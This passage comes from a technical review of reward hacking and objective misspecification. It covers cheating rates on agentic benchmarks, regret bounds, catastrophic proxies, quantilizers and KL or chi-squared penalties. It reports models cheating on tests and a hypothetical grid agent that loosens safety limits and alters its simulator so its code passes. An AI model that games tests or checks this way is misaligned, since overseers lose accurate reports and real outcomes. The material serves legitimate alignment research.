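| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 96 | 0% |

Up to Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures fit the prediction that more capable systems find more flaws. The figures fall sharply for the latest models, so the trend is not inevitable, but the comparison does not explain the fall. The models also ran under different conditions, including different access to the internet and to records of earlier code changes, which often contained the solution.

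A model that stops cheating may fail a task, which removes that task from the count. This accounts for only a small part of the improvement at Anthropic, since Fable 5 still had a cheating rate of 67 per cent on the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed.

Rates of cheating depend heavily on the test. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found rates from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, warns against combining figures from different studies, because the tasks offer different opportunities to cheat and researchers count cheating differently. It considers a comparison within one model family more informative. DeepSeek-V3, which was trained further with reinforcement learning to produce R1-Zero, had a rate of 0.6 per cent on *Reward Hacking Benchmark*. This suggests that optimising for a reward made the model more likely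 to exploit flaws, but the evidence comes from a single pair of models.

An agent that remembers earlier attempts may also learn to cheat. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models played a series of text games that contained a deliberate loophole. Three of the five models exploited it, often only after several games, and a model that had exploited it once almost always did so again.

Reward hacking also makes it harder to tell how capable a model is. Luo and colleagues point out that an agent can pass a task without showing the ability the task is meant to test.

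## How close an objective has to be

Optimising an imperfect proxy does little harm if the proxy is nearly right in every state the system can choose. Suppose U is never more than e away from V in any of those states. Let a be the state that is best for people, and b the state that a hard maximiser chooses. Then

- V(b) ≥ U(b) − e, because U overrates b by at most e
- U(b) ≥ U(a), because the maximiser chose b
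- U(a) ≥ V(a) − e, because U underrates a by at most e

Together these give V(b) ≥ V(a) − 2e, so the regret is at most 2e. On a scale from 0 to 1, if a proxy is never off by more than 0.05, people lose at most 0.1, however many states there are and however thoroughly the system searches them.

The same argument shows that a large loss requires a large error about at least one state. If a hard maximiser loses 0.9, U must be wrong by at least 0.45 about either the state it chose or the best state. In the railway example, U was wrong by 1.0 about the crash.

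The *uniform error* is the largest gap between U and V over all states, while the *average error* is the gap over typical states. The fragility claim is false if "a small error" means a small uniform error. It can be true only if the error is small in some other sense, such as on average, in the numbers that define the objective, or in how many features the objective leaves out. The proxy in Neth's example leaves out only one feature, beauty, but this makes its score wrong by more than 4 in the state with the most beauty.

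### Where the two failures meet

The uniform error can't be small if a representation places close together states that people value very differently. People value the two medical outcomes at 0.9 with consent and 0.1 without it. If both have the same code, U has to give them the same score, and any score is at least 0.4 from one of the two values. The uniform error e is therefore at least 0.4, so the bound allows a loss of 0.8, the whole difference in value between the outcomes.

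Giving the outcomes slightly different codes barely helps if U changes slowly. If the codes are 0.01 apart and U changes by at most 2 per unit of distance, the two scores differ by at most 0.02, and the score for at least one of the outcomes is still off by at least 0.39.

A system that chose between the outcomes at random would lose 0.4 on average. But if operating without consent saves a little time and the proxy slightly rewards speed, a hard maximiser will always operate without consent and lose the full 0.8. The jump in V causes a large error in U, and optimisation makes the system choose the worse outcome every time instead of occasionally.

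U can also have large errors when V changes gently and every state has its own code. In that case, the learned objective changes abruptly.

### Errors that look small

Developers usually check a reward model by testing how well it predicts human choices on a sample of answers, which measures average error. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the statistics of reward models, points out that a model can be accurate on average over the comparisons in its data and still cause large regret, because optimisation tends to select the answers the model overrates.

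The share of answers that a proxy scores wrongly can therefore be a poor guide to the harm. *Chasing the Tail* (2025), a study of rewards for language models, considers a proxy that reverses the order of the worst answers but scores the others correctly. Suppose true quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the proxy reverses everything below 0.5. Half of its scores are wrong, but a hard maximiser still picks the best answer because the reversed scores all stay below 0.5. The study concludes that over-optimisation comes mainly from errors in the high-reward region, and that ranking good answers accurately is enough to guide training well. The railway proxy is wrong about only one state, yet it causes a crash.

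An error can also look small because of the units. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, point out that two reward functions can be arbitrarily close by an ordinary measure of distance and still rank all behaviour in opposite orders. Suppose V runs from −0.01 to 0.01 and U is −V. The two never differ by more than 0.02, but a system that maximises U causes the worst possible outcome. The 2e bound still holds, since the regret is 0.02 and 2e is 0.04, but it is useless because V's entire range is only 0.02. For the bound to be useful, e has to be small compared with the differences in value at stake.

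Skalse and colleagues designed a distance between objectives that avoids this problem. They first convert each reward function to a standard form, which removes certain differences that never affect the ranking of behaviour. They then divide each function by its size and measure how far apart the results are. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) describes a version in which the distance runs from 0 to 1, and an objective with its sign flipped is at distance 1 from the original.

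Skalse and colleagues prove that this distance gives both an upper and a lower bound on worst-case regret. Optimising one objective can't do much harm by the standards of another that is close to it, but if the two are far apart, some way of optimising one does harm by the standards of the other. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) had already bounded regret using an earlier distance, but only for behaviour that is optimal under one of the two objectives. Skalse and colleagues argue that the earlier distance does not limit worst-case regret as they define it.

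Computing either distance requires the true reward, so researchers can use them only in artificial worlds where they chose the reward themselves.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a case where a very small error in the reward completely changes what the system does. The proxy gives a slight reward for reaching a state that is useful only as a step towards the real goal. Suppose the real goal is worth 1 for each day spent there, but even the best strategy gets there only one day in 1,000, for an average of 0.001 a day. If the proxy also gives 0.01 for each day at the intermediate state, staying there scores ten times as much as the real goal does. The system therefore stays there forever and achieves nothing that people wanted. The proxy is never wrong by more than 0.01 a day, but that error is large compared with the 0.001 a day that the best strategy could achieve.

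### One wrong state in a million

Cross and colleagues considered agents whose training guarantees that their objective is close to human values in some specific sense. For several such guarantees, they asked whether any objective could satisfy the guarantee and still be *catastrophic* when the agent optimises the world for it. They call an objective catastrophic if the expected value of V falls to its lowest possible level as optimisation power grows without limit, whatever the starting probabilities and whatever method the optimiser uses.

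The simplest model has a finite number of states, each worth between 0 and 1. Training guarantees that the proxy U and the true objective V differ in at most a fraction β of the states. If no state is worth exactly 1 and people value some states more than others, then a catastrophic proxy exists whenever β allows even one wrong state. This proxy matches V except that it gives the worst state a score of 1. That state now has the highest score, so every optimiser eventually ends up there.

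The railway proxy is an example of this construction. It misjudges one setting out of four, which is not near-perfect agreement, but each extra switch doubles the number of settings. With 20 switches there are 1,048,576 settings, so misjudging one of them is an error rate below one in a million. A test of 10,000 settings chosen at random would miss the error about 99 per cent of the time.

How strongly the system optimises matters a great deal here. One optimiser that Cross and colleagues describe, the *Boltzmann optimiser*, gives each state a probability proportional to

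starting probability × exp(k × U)

where k is the optimisation power. Suppose that about half of the 1,048,576 settings are worth 0.9 and the rest 0.1, apart from one crash worth 0. The proxy is right about every setting except the crash, which it scores at 1. If all settings start out equally likely, the results are as follows.

| Optimisation power (k) | Average U | Average V | Chance of the crash |
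|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | About 1 in a million |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | About 5 in a million |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 4% |
| 150 | 0.99 | 0.12 | 86% |
| 200 | 1.00 | 0.001 | 99.9% |

At k = 10, people get almost all the value they could have had, and the misjudged setting hardly matters. From there the system can raise the proxy by only another 0.1, but doing so destroys nearly all of that value.

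Perfect states make a catastrophic proxy harder to construct. If people assign at least three different levels of value to the states, a catastrophic proxy has to give the wrong value to every perfect state and at least one other. With 1,000 perfect states out of 1,048,576, it needs at least 1,001 errors, which is still less than 0.1 per cent of the total.

This protection is weaker than it seems, partly because it depends on a strict definition of catastrophe, under which a proxy is catastrophic only if every optimiser ends in disaster. Suppose the proxy scores the crash at 1 but also correctly scores one perfect setting at 1. Some optimisers would choose the perfect setting and others would cause the crash. The proxy wouldn't count as catastrophic, but it would still be unsafe to rely on.

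### A spike in the learned objective

Cross and colleagues' second model has infinitely many states. Each state is a list of n numbers between 0 and 1, which could describe the positions of a fixed number of atoms in a box. Both U and V are continuous, and each reaches 0 at some state and 1 at some state. Training guarantees that, for a state drawn from a smooth distribution of test cases, the probability that U and V differ by more than a tolerance α is less than β.

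They prove that some catastrophic proxy satisfies this guarantee however small α and β are, as long as neither is zero. The idea is to add a thin spike to V at its worst state. Suppose the world has one dimension, the test states are spread evenly over it, and developers require U to be within 0.02 of V on more than 99.9 per cent of states. One can build the proxy in three steps:

1. Copy V, but raise any value below 0.01 to 0.01 and lower any value above 0.99 to 0.99. This changes no state by more than 0.01.
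2. Choose a state where V is 0, and within 0.0002 of it make U rise to a peak of 1.
3. Somewhere else, add an equally narrow dip down to 0, so that U still covers the whole range from 0 to 1.

The spike and the dip together take up 0.08 per cent of the world, so U passes the test. The only state with a score of 1 under U is the worst state for people, and enough optimisation of U leads to that state.

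V may change very gently throughout this world, but U rises by almost 1 over a distance of 0.0002, a slope of nearly 5,000. Weak optimisation would rarely land on the spike, and a system that only moved uphill from where it started would usually stop at an ordinary peak. The theorem, though, assumes an optimiser that eventually finds the highest score wherever it is.

Requiring U to be smooth rules out such spikes in one dimension, where a spike that takes up little space has to be steep, but not in many dimensions. With 100 dimensions, a region that covers half the range in each one contains only 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the space, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹. U could rise gradually to its highest score in the middle of that region, with a slope of only about 4, and random testing would almost never find the rise.

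Testing the worst state does not solve the problem either. Cross and colleagues note that if V has a single worst state and every test is of that state, U has to be roughly right there, which prevents total catastrophe. But the spike can be in a state right beside it that is almost as bad.

Keeping the uniform error small would prevent these failures, but this is hard to verify. Testing a sample of states can't establish the error at the states between them, and a change in a tiny region can raise the uniform error from almost zero to almost 1.

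### The right features with the wrong weights

In the third model, training guarantees that the agent cares about every feature people care about, but not that it scores states correctly. More of any feature therefore always raises U if the rest stay the same. U and V may disagree only about how much of one feature is worth giving up for another.

Such an agent always seeks a state on the *trade-off frontier*, the set of states where no feature can increase without another decreasing. It therefore avoids any state that is needlessly bad in every respect. But Cross and colleagues prove that, whenever the possible amounts of each feature are limited, every state on the frontier is the unique best state for some proxy of this kind. The worst case is therefore the state on the frontier that people value least.

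The paper's example is an agent that runs a restaurant on a fixed budget and cares about both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Better ingredients make customers happier but leave money for fewer meals. One point on the frontier has the most meals and no satisfaction, and some proxy that rewards both features scores that point highest.

In Neth's example, V is happiness plus beauty, and the frontier ends at the state with 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. Suppose the proxy now includes both but gives happiness too much weight.

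| Weight of happiness relative to beauty | V of the chosen state | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 6.64 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 6.64 | 0.003 |
| 2 | 6.47 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 5.80 | 0.85 |
| 20 | 4.25 | 2.40 |

At a weight of 20, the outcome is the same as if the proxy had left out beauty. Without a limit on the weights, guaranteeing that the agent values every feature would not improve the worst case. But modest errors in the weights do people very little harm, because the frontier curves, so a small change in the weights moves the chosen state only a short way along it.

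On a straight frontier, a tiny error can move the system a very long way and still do little harm. Suppose x + y can be at most 10, neither can be negative, and

V = 1.01x + y
U = x + 1.01y

People would choose (10, 0), but the system chooses the opposite corner, (0, 10). V falls only from 10.1 to 10. The largest difference between U and V in any possible state is 0.1, so the bound limits the loss to 0.2. A future can therefore look very different from the one people would have chosen and be only slightly worse.

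With V = 2x + y and U = x + 2y, the system makes the same move between corners, and V falls from 20 to 10. In both cases, the error in the weights determines the size of the loss.

A fully catastrophic proxy is possible in this model only if the set of possible states has an unusual shape. The set must include a state that every other possible state improves on in at least one feature and falls short of in at least one other. Cross and colleagues call such shapes possible but "not terribly natural". Partial catastrophe is much easier to produce.

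### How much people would have to specify

Cross and colleagues show that bad proxies exist. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Henrik Marklund, Alex Infanger and Benjamin Van Roy tried to prove a stronger result, a lower limit on how much a proxy must specify before a capable agent can safely maximise it.

Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparing two kinds of ignorance. An agent with an *uninformed policy* acts without knowing anything about the world or human values. For example, a robot controlled by an untrained network will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. They call the expected value of the best such policy the *contemporary value*, because it represents roughly where people stand before they deploy any AI. An agent with an *uninformed objective* understands the world perfectly but pursues a goal unrelated to human values,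 so it may rearrange the world into something nobody wants. The best expected value under such an objective is the *primordial value*, which Marklund and colleagues assume is much lower. An outcome is catastrophic if its value falls below a chosen threshold between the primordial and contemporary values.

On this definition, competence causes the harm. If a coding agent that manages an electricity grid's software made random edits, nobody would accept them, so it would do little damage. But suppose a highly capable agent is rewarded for keeping power cuts rare and for passing simulated safety tests. Most power cuts happen because sensors detect a problem and shut equipment down, so the agent loosens the limits that trigger a shutdown. It then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. The grid is now at risk of a catastrophic blackout. The grid's owners could correct the reward once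 they understood the trick, but they could not list every such trick in advance.

The main theorem gives the least information, in bits, that the proxy must contain about human values if the agent is to stay above the threshold on average:

information ≥ (1 / p) × D

Here p is the highest probability, averaged over the worlds the agent might be in, with which a capable agent could bring about any one outcome. D is a KL divergence that reflects how hard it is to pick out a safe outcome, and it grows as the primordial value approaches zero. The factor 1/p appears because any one safe outcome will probably turn out to be impossible, so the proxy has to cover a long list of them.

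For example, suppose the threshold is 0.5, the primordial term in D is 0.01, and no outcome can be achieved with probability above one in a billion. D is then about 2.3 bits, and the proxy needs at least 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes. That is a lot of information about human values, but much less than the text developers already use to train language models.

Marklund and colleagues expect the real figure to be far higher. They suggest that describing one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes. But fully describing an outcome takes more information than identifying a safe one, perhaps much more. If one outcome in 100 were safe, identifying a safe one would take fewer than 7 bits. Their conclusion that a safe objective would be impractically long depends on safe outcomes being extraordinarily rare.

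How close an objective has to be also depends on how well values generalise. The theorem assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. A second version lets an agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not between groups. Marklund and colleagues argue that this might not reduce the requirement much, because if one outcome in a group is impossible, the similar ones probably are too. But the theorem doesn't cover the way people's values seem to carry over between very different situations. For example, someone who objects to operations without consent will object to them in any hospital and for any disease, so one short rule applies across many groups.

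Two further assumptions narrow the result. People must fix the objective before the agent learns about its world, and the objective must score only outcomes, without directly scoring how the agent brought them about.

A final theorem, which they call *Goldilocks' Law*, concerns agents with limited capability. They limit the agent by making it maximise

λ × expected proxy score − KL divergence from a harmless starting policy

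where λ is the optimisation pressure. At λ = 0 the agent keeps to the starting policy and achieves the contemporary value. As λ grows without limit, it becomes a hard maximiser. They prove that for any positive amount of information, however small, some proxy containing no more than that amount beats the contemporary value at some λ in between, provided that some of the harmless policies are in fact better than others.

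The solution to this problem has the same form as the Boltzmann optimiser, with λ in place of k. The table of railway settings follows the same pattern: the result is middling at zero pressure, best at moderate pressure, and disastrous at high pressure. But Goldilocks' Law is an existence result, and the improvement it guarantees may be tiny.

### Whether training would produce such a proxy

Cross and colleagues raise the main objection to their work themselves. They show that a catastrophic proxy can pass a strict test, but not that training is likely to produce one. Nobody would expect a network to learn human values perfectly except for a single spike at the worst possible state. They say this construction is not particularly natural, and they expect that most natural proxies that passed a strong test would be well aligned.

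Estimating the risk requires a probability for each objective that training might produce. Networks seem to favour simple functions, so a natural choice is a *simplicity prior*, which gives a function a higher probability if a shorter computer program can describe it. But the length of a program depends on the programming language. A catastrophic proxy might take a million symbols to describe in one language but only one symbol in a language designed for that purpose, which would make it one of the most likely functions. The follow-up post *the probability of an event under a simplicity prior* argues that if a test admits even one catastrophic proxy, the choice of language can make catastrophe highly likely or arbitrarily unlikely. An estimate would have to start from the kinds of function that real training methods favour.

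The same contrast between possible and likely errors appears in research on how an AI system can infer what people want from what they do. The system needs a model of human behaviour, and the model is never perfect. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that when actions can vary continuously, there is always some pattern of human behaviour that differs very slightly from the model but leads the system to infer a badly wrong reward. Like the spike, this pattern is contrived, because its difference from the model falls exactly on the actions that the system happens to observe.

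They then prove that the danger disappears under a condition called *strong log-concavity*. Roughly, it means that as the reward for something rises, people never go back to an option they had started to like less. Someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla does not switch to vanilla when chocolate gets better. The expected squared error in the inferred reward is then at most

(2 / c) × average error of the human model

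where c measures how strongly the condition holds, and the model's error is a KL divergence. With c = 1, halving the model's error from 0.02 to 0.01 halves the limit from 0.04 to 0.02. In simulated tasks, and in a test based on how real people played a simple game about landing a spacecraft, small errors in the model did not cause large errors in the reward.

This is good evidence that a worst case can exist without being typical. But the evidence concerns errors in the numbers that define the reward, not the harm from optimising that reward. Hong and colleagues did not try to limit the harm, because some environments amplify even small disagreements between the learned reward and the true one.

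There is also some evidence that trained networks contain spikes. The cat detector's strong response to noisy pictures came from ordinary training. However, an agent in the world can't search for spikes as freely as a program that adjusts pixels.

A single bad spike can also be enough to make a hard maximiser fail, and there are many settings where one could occur. Suppose each of the 1,048,576 railway settings had an independent one-in-a-million chance of being a disaster that the proxy scores above every good setting. The chance of at least one such setting would be about 65 per cent. If the chance per setting were one in a billion, it would be about 0.1 per cent. Real errors are not independent, since a network that misjudges one setting will often misjudge similar ones. Nobody has measured the rate of such errors for any objective that a powerful agent might pursue.

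## Mild optimisation: what it prevents and what it does not

A system that stops short of the highest possible score is less likely to end up in the few states that its objective badly misjudges. Mild optimisation covers any design that works this way, including the early-stopping rule of Karwowski and colleagues. The hard part is holding the system back enough to avoid disasters while still getting useful work out of it.

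### Why "good enough" does not rule out extreme plans

The simplest approach is *satisficing*, which means accepting any option whose score reaches a set threshold. Suppose a hospital asks an AI system for a plan that cuts waiting times by 10 per cent. Hiring two more nurses would do it, but so would falsifying the records or turning away everyone with a complicated illness. A satisficer has no reason to prefer hiring nurses, because all three plans reach the threshold, and the threshold does not limit how harmful a plan can be.

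A satisficer could also pass almost any threshold by handing the job to a hard maximiser. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) calls this an obvious objection to satisficing, since maximising can be an extremely effective way to reach a target.

The outcome depends largely on how the system chooses among the plans that pass. If it picked at random from plans a hospital manager might well propose, it would probably hire the nurses.

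### How a quantilizer works

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, turned this idea into an exact rule in *Quantilizers* (2016). A quantilizer chooses an action as follows:

1. Start from a base distribution D, such as the actions a person might take in this situation, each weighted by how likely the person is to take it.
2. Rank the actions by their proxy score U.
3. Keep the top fraction q of the distribution, measured by probability.
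4. Pick at random from what remains, in proportion to the original probabilities.

With q = 1, the system imitates the base distribution. As q approaches zero, it becomes a hard maximiser that can choose only actions the base distribution includes.

Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, sets out the proof of Taylor's guarantee. Keeping only a fraction q of the distribution multiplies the probability of each remaining action by at most 1/q. If Q(a) is the probability that the quantilizer picks action a, then

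Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

Now let c(a) be the harm from action a that the proxy overlooks, and assume that it is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

average harm from the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × average harm from the base distribution

A quantilizer that picks from the top 10 per cent of actions does at most 10 times as much harm on average as picking from the base distribution would. For the top 1 per cent, the limit is 100 times. These limits hold even if nobody knows which actions are harmful.

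Taylor also proved that no other rule with the same guarantee achieves a higher proxy score. If a rule picked some action more than 1/q times as often as the base distribution does, all the overlooked harm might come from that action, and the average harm would then exceed the limit. A rule with the guarantee therefore can't raise any action's probability by more than a factor of 1/q. A quantilizer achieves the highest proxy score possible under this constraint by raising the probability of the highest-scoring actions by the full factor.

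The guarantee also makes a proxy's average error more informative for a quantilizer than for a hard maximiser. Suppose a proxy is within 0.02 of V on more than 99.9 per cent of the base distribution, the kind of test that Cross and colleagues' catastrophic proxies pass. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 will choose one of the misjudged states less than 1 per cent of the time, wherever those states are.

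### Thin errors and broad errors

Given a million equally likely actions, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks at random from the 10,000 with the highest scores. If the top-scoring action would make people lose 1,000 units of value, a hard maximiser always chooses it, while the quantilizer chooses it once in 10,000 times, for an average loss of 0.1 units.

If the proxy wrongly places 3,000 actions that each lose 1,000 in the top 10,000, the quantilizer picks one of them 30 per cent of the time and loses 300 on average. Taylor's guarantee still holds, because choosing at random from all million actions would lose 3 on average, and the guarantee allows up to 100 times that.

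The next table shows how these losses change with q. In the last column, the 3,000 harmful actions have the 3,000 highest scores.

| Rule | Average rank by proxy score | Loss with one harmful action | Loss with 3,000 harmful actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base distribution (q = 1) | 50th percentile | 0.001 | 3 |
| q = 0.1 | 95th percentile | 0.01 | 30 |
| q = 0.01 | 99.5th percentile | 0.1 | 300 |
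| q = 0.001 | 99.95th percentile | 1 | 1,000 |
| Hard maximiser | Top | 1,000 | 1,000 |

A quantilizer guards well against thin errors, which affect only a tiny share of the base distribution, but not against broad ones. Narrow cliffs in a learned concept are thin errors. In the medical example, a hard maximiser always operates without consent. If surgeons do this once in 100,000 operations, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 that imitates them will do it at most once in 1,000. This protection comes entirely from what surgeons normally do, not from a better representation, and it would disappear if they skipped consent in one operation in 100.

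Hidden benefits can also weaken the guarantee. Suppose the proxy leaves out a benefit of 100 in half of the actions people take and a harm of 100 in the other half. These cancel out on average, so the base distribution looks harmless. But if the harmful half has the higher proxy scores, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 picks only from that half and causes a harm of 100 every time. Carey proves that if hidden benefits can be arbitrarily large and hidden harms cannot, the best guarantee comes from either pure imitation or pure maximisation, not a quantilizer in between. If neither has a limit, only imitation offers any guarantee.

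Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed proxies. In one, a robot was supposed to hop forward, but its proxy rewarded leaning forward. A system trained to maximise that proxy leaned forward and fell over. In a pinball game, the maximiser trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it could bounce and score points indefinitely.

The quantilizers, trained on recordings of people playing, did better than the maximisers on the true measure in all three tasks. One of them, with q = 0.01, clearly beat plain imitation on the hopping task, but on the other two tasks the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Scarce data may be part of the reason. Carey had 380 recordings of pinball, so the top 1 per cent would contain only about four games.

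### Penalties for drifting from a reference model

Developers of language models commonly use a related method. They start with a *reference model*, usually the model as it was before they trained it on a reward, and penalise the new model for drifting away from it. Training then aims to maximise

average U − β × KL(π‖π₀)

where π is the new model's way of choosing answers, π₀ is the reference model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence is

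KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(a) × log(π(a) / π₀(a))

summed over all possible answers a. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*, about 1.44 bits. If the reference model never gives some answer, any model that might give it has an infinite KL divergence, so the penalty rules that answer out completely.

A quantilizer caps how much the probability of each action can rise, while a KL penalty limits only an average over actions. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a KL divergence of log 100, about 4.6 nats, from its base distribution. Another policy with the same divergence could choose the single harmful action in a million about 38 per cent of the time, and so lose 380 on average, compared with 0.1 for the quantilizer. Training would favour this policy only if the harmful action's proxy score were far higher than those of all the other actions.

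### When the KL penalty fails

A heavy tail produces such extreme scores. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the reference model's answers have heavy-tailed proxy scores, some policy can achieve an arbitrarily high average proxy score while keeping its KL divergence from the reference model arbitrarily close to zero.

A policy can raise its average score with little KL divergence from the base policy by giving answers with enormous scores, but very rarely. Suppose a score from the base policy exceeds any x above 1 with probability 1/x³. Raising the chance of exceeding 1,000 from one in a billion to one in 100 adds about 15 to the average score, with a divergence of 0.15 nats. Raising the chance of exceeding 100,000 to one in 10,000 also adds about 15, but with a divergence of only 0.002 nats. If scores followed a bell curve with standard deviation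 1, adding 15 to the average would require a divergence of at least 112 nats.

The second policy changes only about one answer in 10,000, so people are hardly better off. If V has a light tail, its average returns to the reference model's level as the KL divergence approaches zero, however high the proxy gets. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, although the outcome is only as bad as not optimising. Cross and colleagues mean something much worse by a catastrophe.

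The theorem doesn't show that training would find such a policy. When developers subtract a KL penalty from the score, Kwa and colleagues think the proxy score and the divergence will more likely both keep growing as the penalty weakens, in which case V may grow too. They are more worried about training with a fixed limit on the divergence, because a model can then raise its score by making its rare exploits more extreme, and may give up quality elsewhere to stay within the limit.

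Their results are more encouraging when errors have a light tail and don't depend on V. V can then grow without limit as the penalty weakens, provided that V itself has a light tail and no upper bound. Both conditions on the errors matter. In one of their examples, the errors follow a bell curve for middling values of V and are zero elsewhere. These errors average zero at every level of V, but strict enough selection still brings V back to its original average, because only options with middling V can get a large boost from error.

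A quantilizer would stop the model from exploiting enormous scores, since it uses only their order. But if q is very small, V would still improve little, because very strict selection brings V back towards its average when errors have a heavy tail.

Two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one called Starling with 7 billion, were tested to see whether real proxies have heavy tails. Each model scored 30,000 sequences of random text fragments, and Starling scored another 16,000 sequences written by a language model. The scores mostly looked like a bell curve, though one set was ambiguous.

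Random samples rarely reach the far end of a tail, so they also searched for text that Starling would score as highly as possible. The highest-scoring text they found was so unlikely under the reference model that using it for 1 per cent of answers would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03. This is good evidence that a KL penalty would outweigh the gain from that exploit. But the search covered a tiny fraction of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible texts, and both models are small by current standards.

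Light tails make the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured harder to explain, since light-tailed errors shouldn't cause it if they are independent of the true value, V. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors do depend on V, because answers that exploit a reward model tend to be bad in other ways. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why training on imperfect reward models has worked as well as it has.

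Developers could cap the reward to remove a heavy tail, but this can introduce a new error. For example, a trading system with capped rewards would get the same reward whether it lost a million dollars or a billion.

### Penalising unusual states as well as unusual actions

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose two changes to the usual penalty. They replace the KL divergence with the *chi-squared divergence* (χ²), which averages the probability ratio itself instead of its logarithm:

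χ² = average of (π(a) / π₀(a) − 1), over the actions that the new policy takes

When a policy makes an action a million times more likely, the probability ratio is a million, but its logarithm is only about 14. Penalising the ratio therefore discourages rare, extreme exploits far more than penalising the logarithm.

They assume that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of r over the reference policy's ordinary behaviour, and prove that

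gain in V ≥ (1/r) × (gain in U − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

with both gains measured in standard deviations. The reasoning is that one can split the proxy into a part that follows V and a part unrelated to V under the reference policy. Optimisation can inflate the unrelated part by at most √χ² standard deviations, whatever the shape of its tail.

A quantilizer has a χ² of 1/q − 1. Substituting this into the formula shows how much selection a given correlation can support. The table assumes a correlation of 0.9 and proxy scores that follow a bell curve.

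| Fraction kept (q) | Gain in U | Guaranteed gain in V |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | 1.40 | 0.59 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 2.06 | 0.18 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | None (V could fall by up to 1.86) |

The guarantee is best when q is about 0.2 and disappears below about 0.04. It covers the worst case, so the real outcome may be much better. If the errors also followed a bell curve, for example, keeping the top 1 per cent would raise V by 2.4. People could estimate r by rating a sample of ordinary behaviour, but they could not estimate the largest error over all states that way.

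The other change is that Laidlaw and colleagues compare *occupancy measures*, which record how often a policy visits each state and what it does there. The usual penalty compares only the actions taken in each situation, and they show that almost no penalty of this kind can guarantee an improvement in V. Small changes in action can add up to a very different situation. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy gave slightly less insulin than the reference policy each time. Its individual actions looked very similar to the reference policy's, but the patient's glucose ended up far outside the healthy range.

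They tested the penalties in five environments. In the traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed, so a system trained without a penalty blocked the entry ramps to keep the motorway clear. The diabetes proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin, and the pandemic proxy left out the political damage caused by restrictions. In a simple game, a robot could raise its proxy by standing in a sprinkler, where every tomato plant appeared to be watered. For the language model, a larger reward model supplied the "true" reward. The table shows the true reward. Higher is better, and the traffic and diabetes figures are in thousands.

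| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not tried |

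Every penalty prevented the collapse that occurred without one. The new penalty made the biggest difference in the diabetes and tomato tasks, where success depends on the state a policy eventually reaches. It made little difference for the language model, where each answer is a single action and the two ways of comparing policies are equivalent. Even the best penalty recovered little of the possible gain in the pandemic simulation.

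These figures probably overstate how well all the penalties work, because they come from the best setting of β for each method. Developers who can't observe the true reward would have to choose β some other way, though the new penalty worked well over a wider range of settings.

### When the reference model only imitates people

A quantilizer or a KL penalty is only as safe as the behaviour it starts from. People may be trustworthy in some respect, such as never trying to seize control of a computer network, but the reference model is usually trained to predict what people do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that the difference between people and a model that predicts them can make the KL penalty ineffective.

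Suppose people never take some action, but an imitator is uncertain about this and gives it a probability of one in 1,000. The imitator is still very close to people by its training measure, which is how well it predicts what people actually do. A policy that copies the imitator exactly has a KL penalty of zero, but its KL divergence from people is infinite because it sometimes takes an action they never take.

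The danger is greatest in new situations. Cohen and colleagues consider an ideal imitator that considers every possible computer program for human behaviour and gives shorter ones more weight. For any program that fits the data so far, a slightly longer one behaves identically until some new event occurs, then switches to maximising the proxy. Past data cannot distinguish the two, so if describing the switch takes 20 extra bits, the imitator must give the longer program a probability of roughly one in a million. A policy can therefore maximise the proxy from that point on while diverging from the imitator by only about 20 bits, or 14 nats, in total.

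More training data barely helps, because an event stops being unprecedented only once it has happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

No real network is an ideal imitator, so Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an open language model. A model played a teacher, and a second copy of Mixtral played a student. The teacher earned a reward when the student's replies sounded positive. The researchers limited the teacher's total KL divergence from unmodified Mixtral to 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

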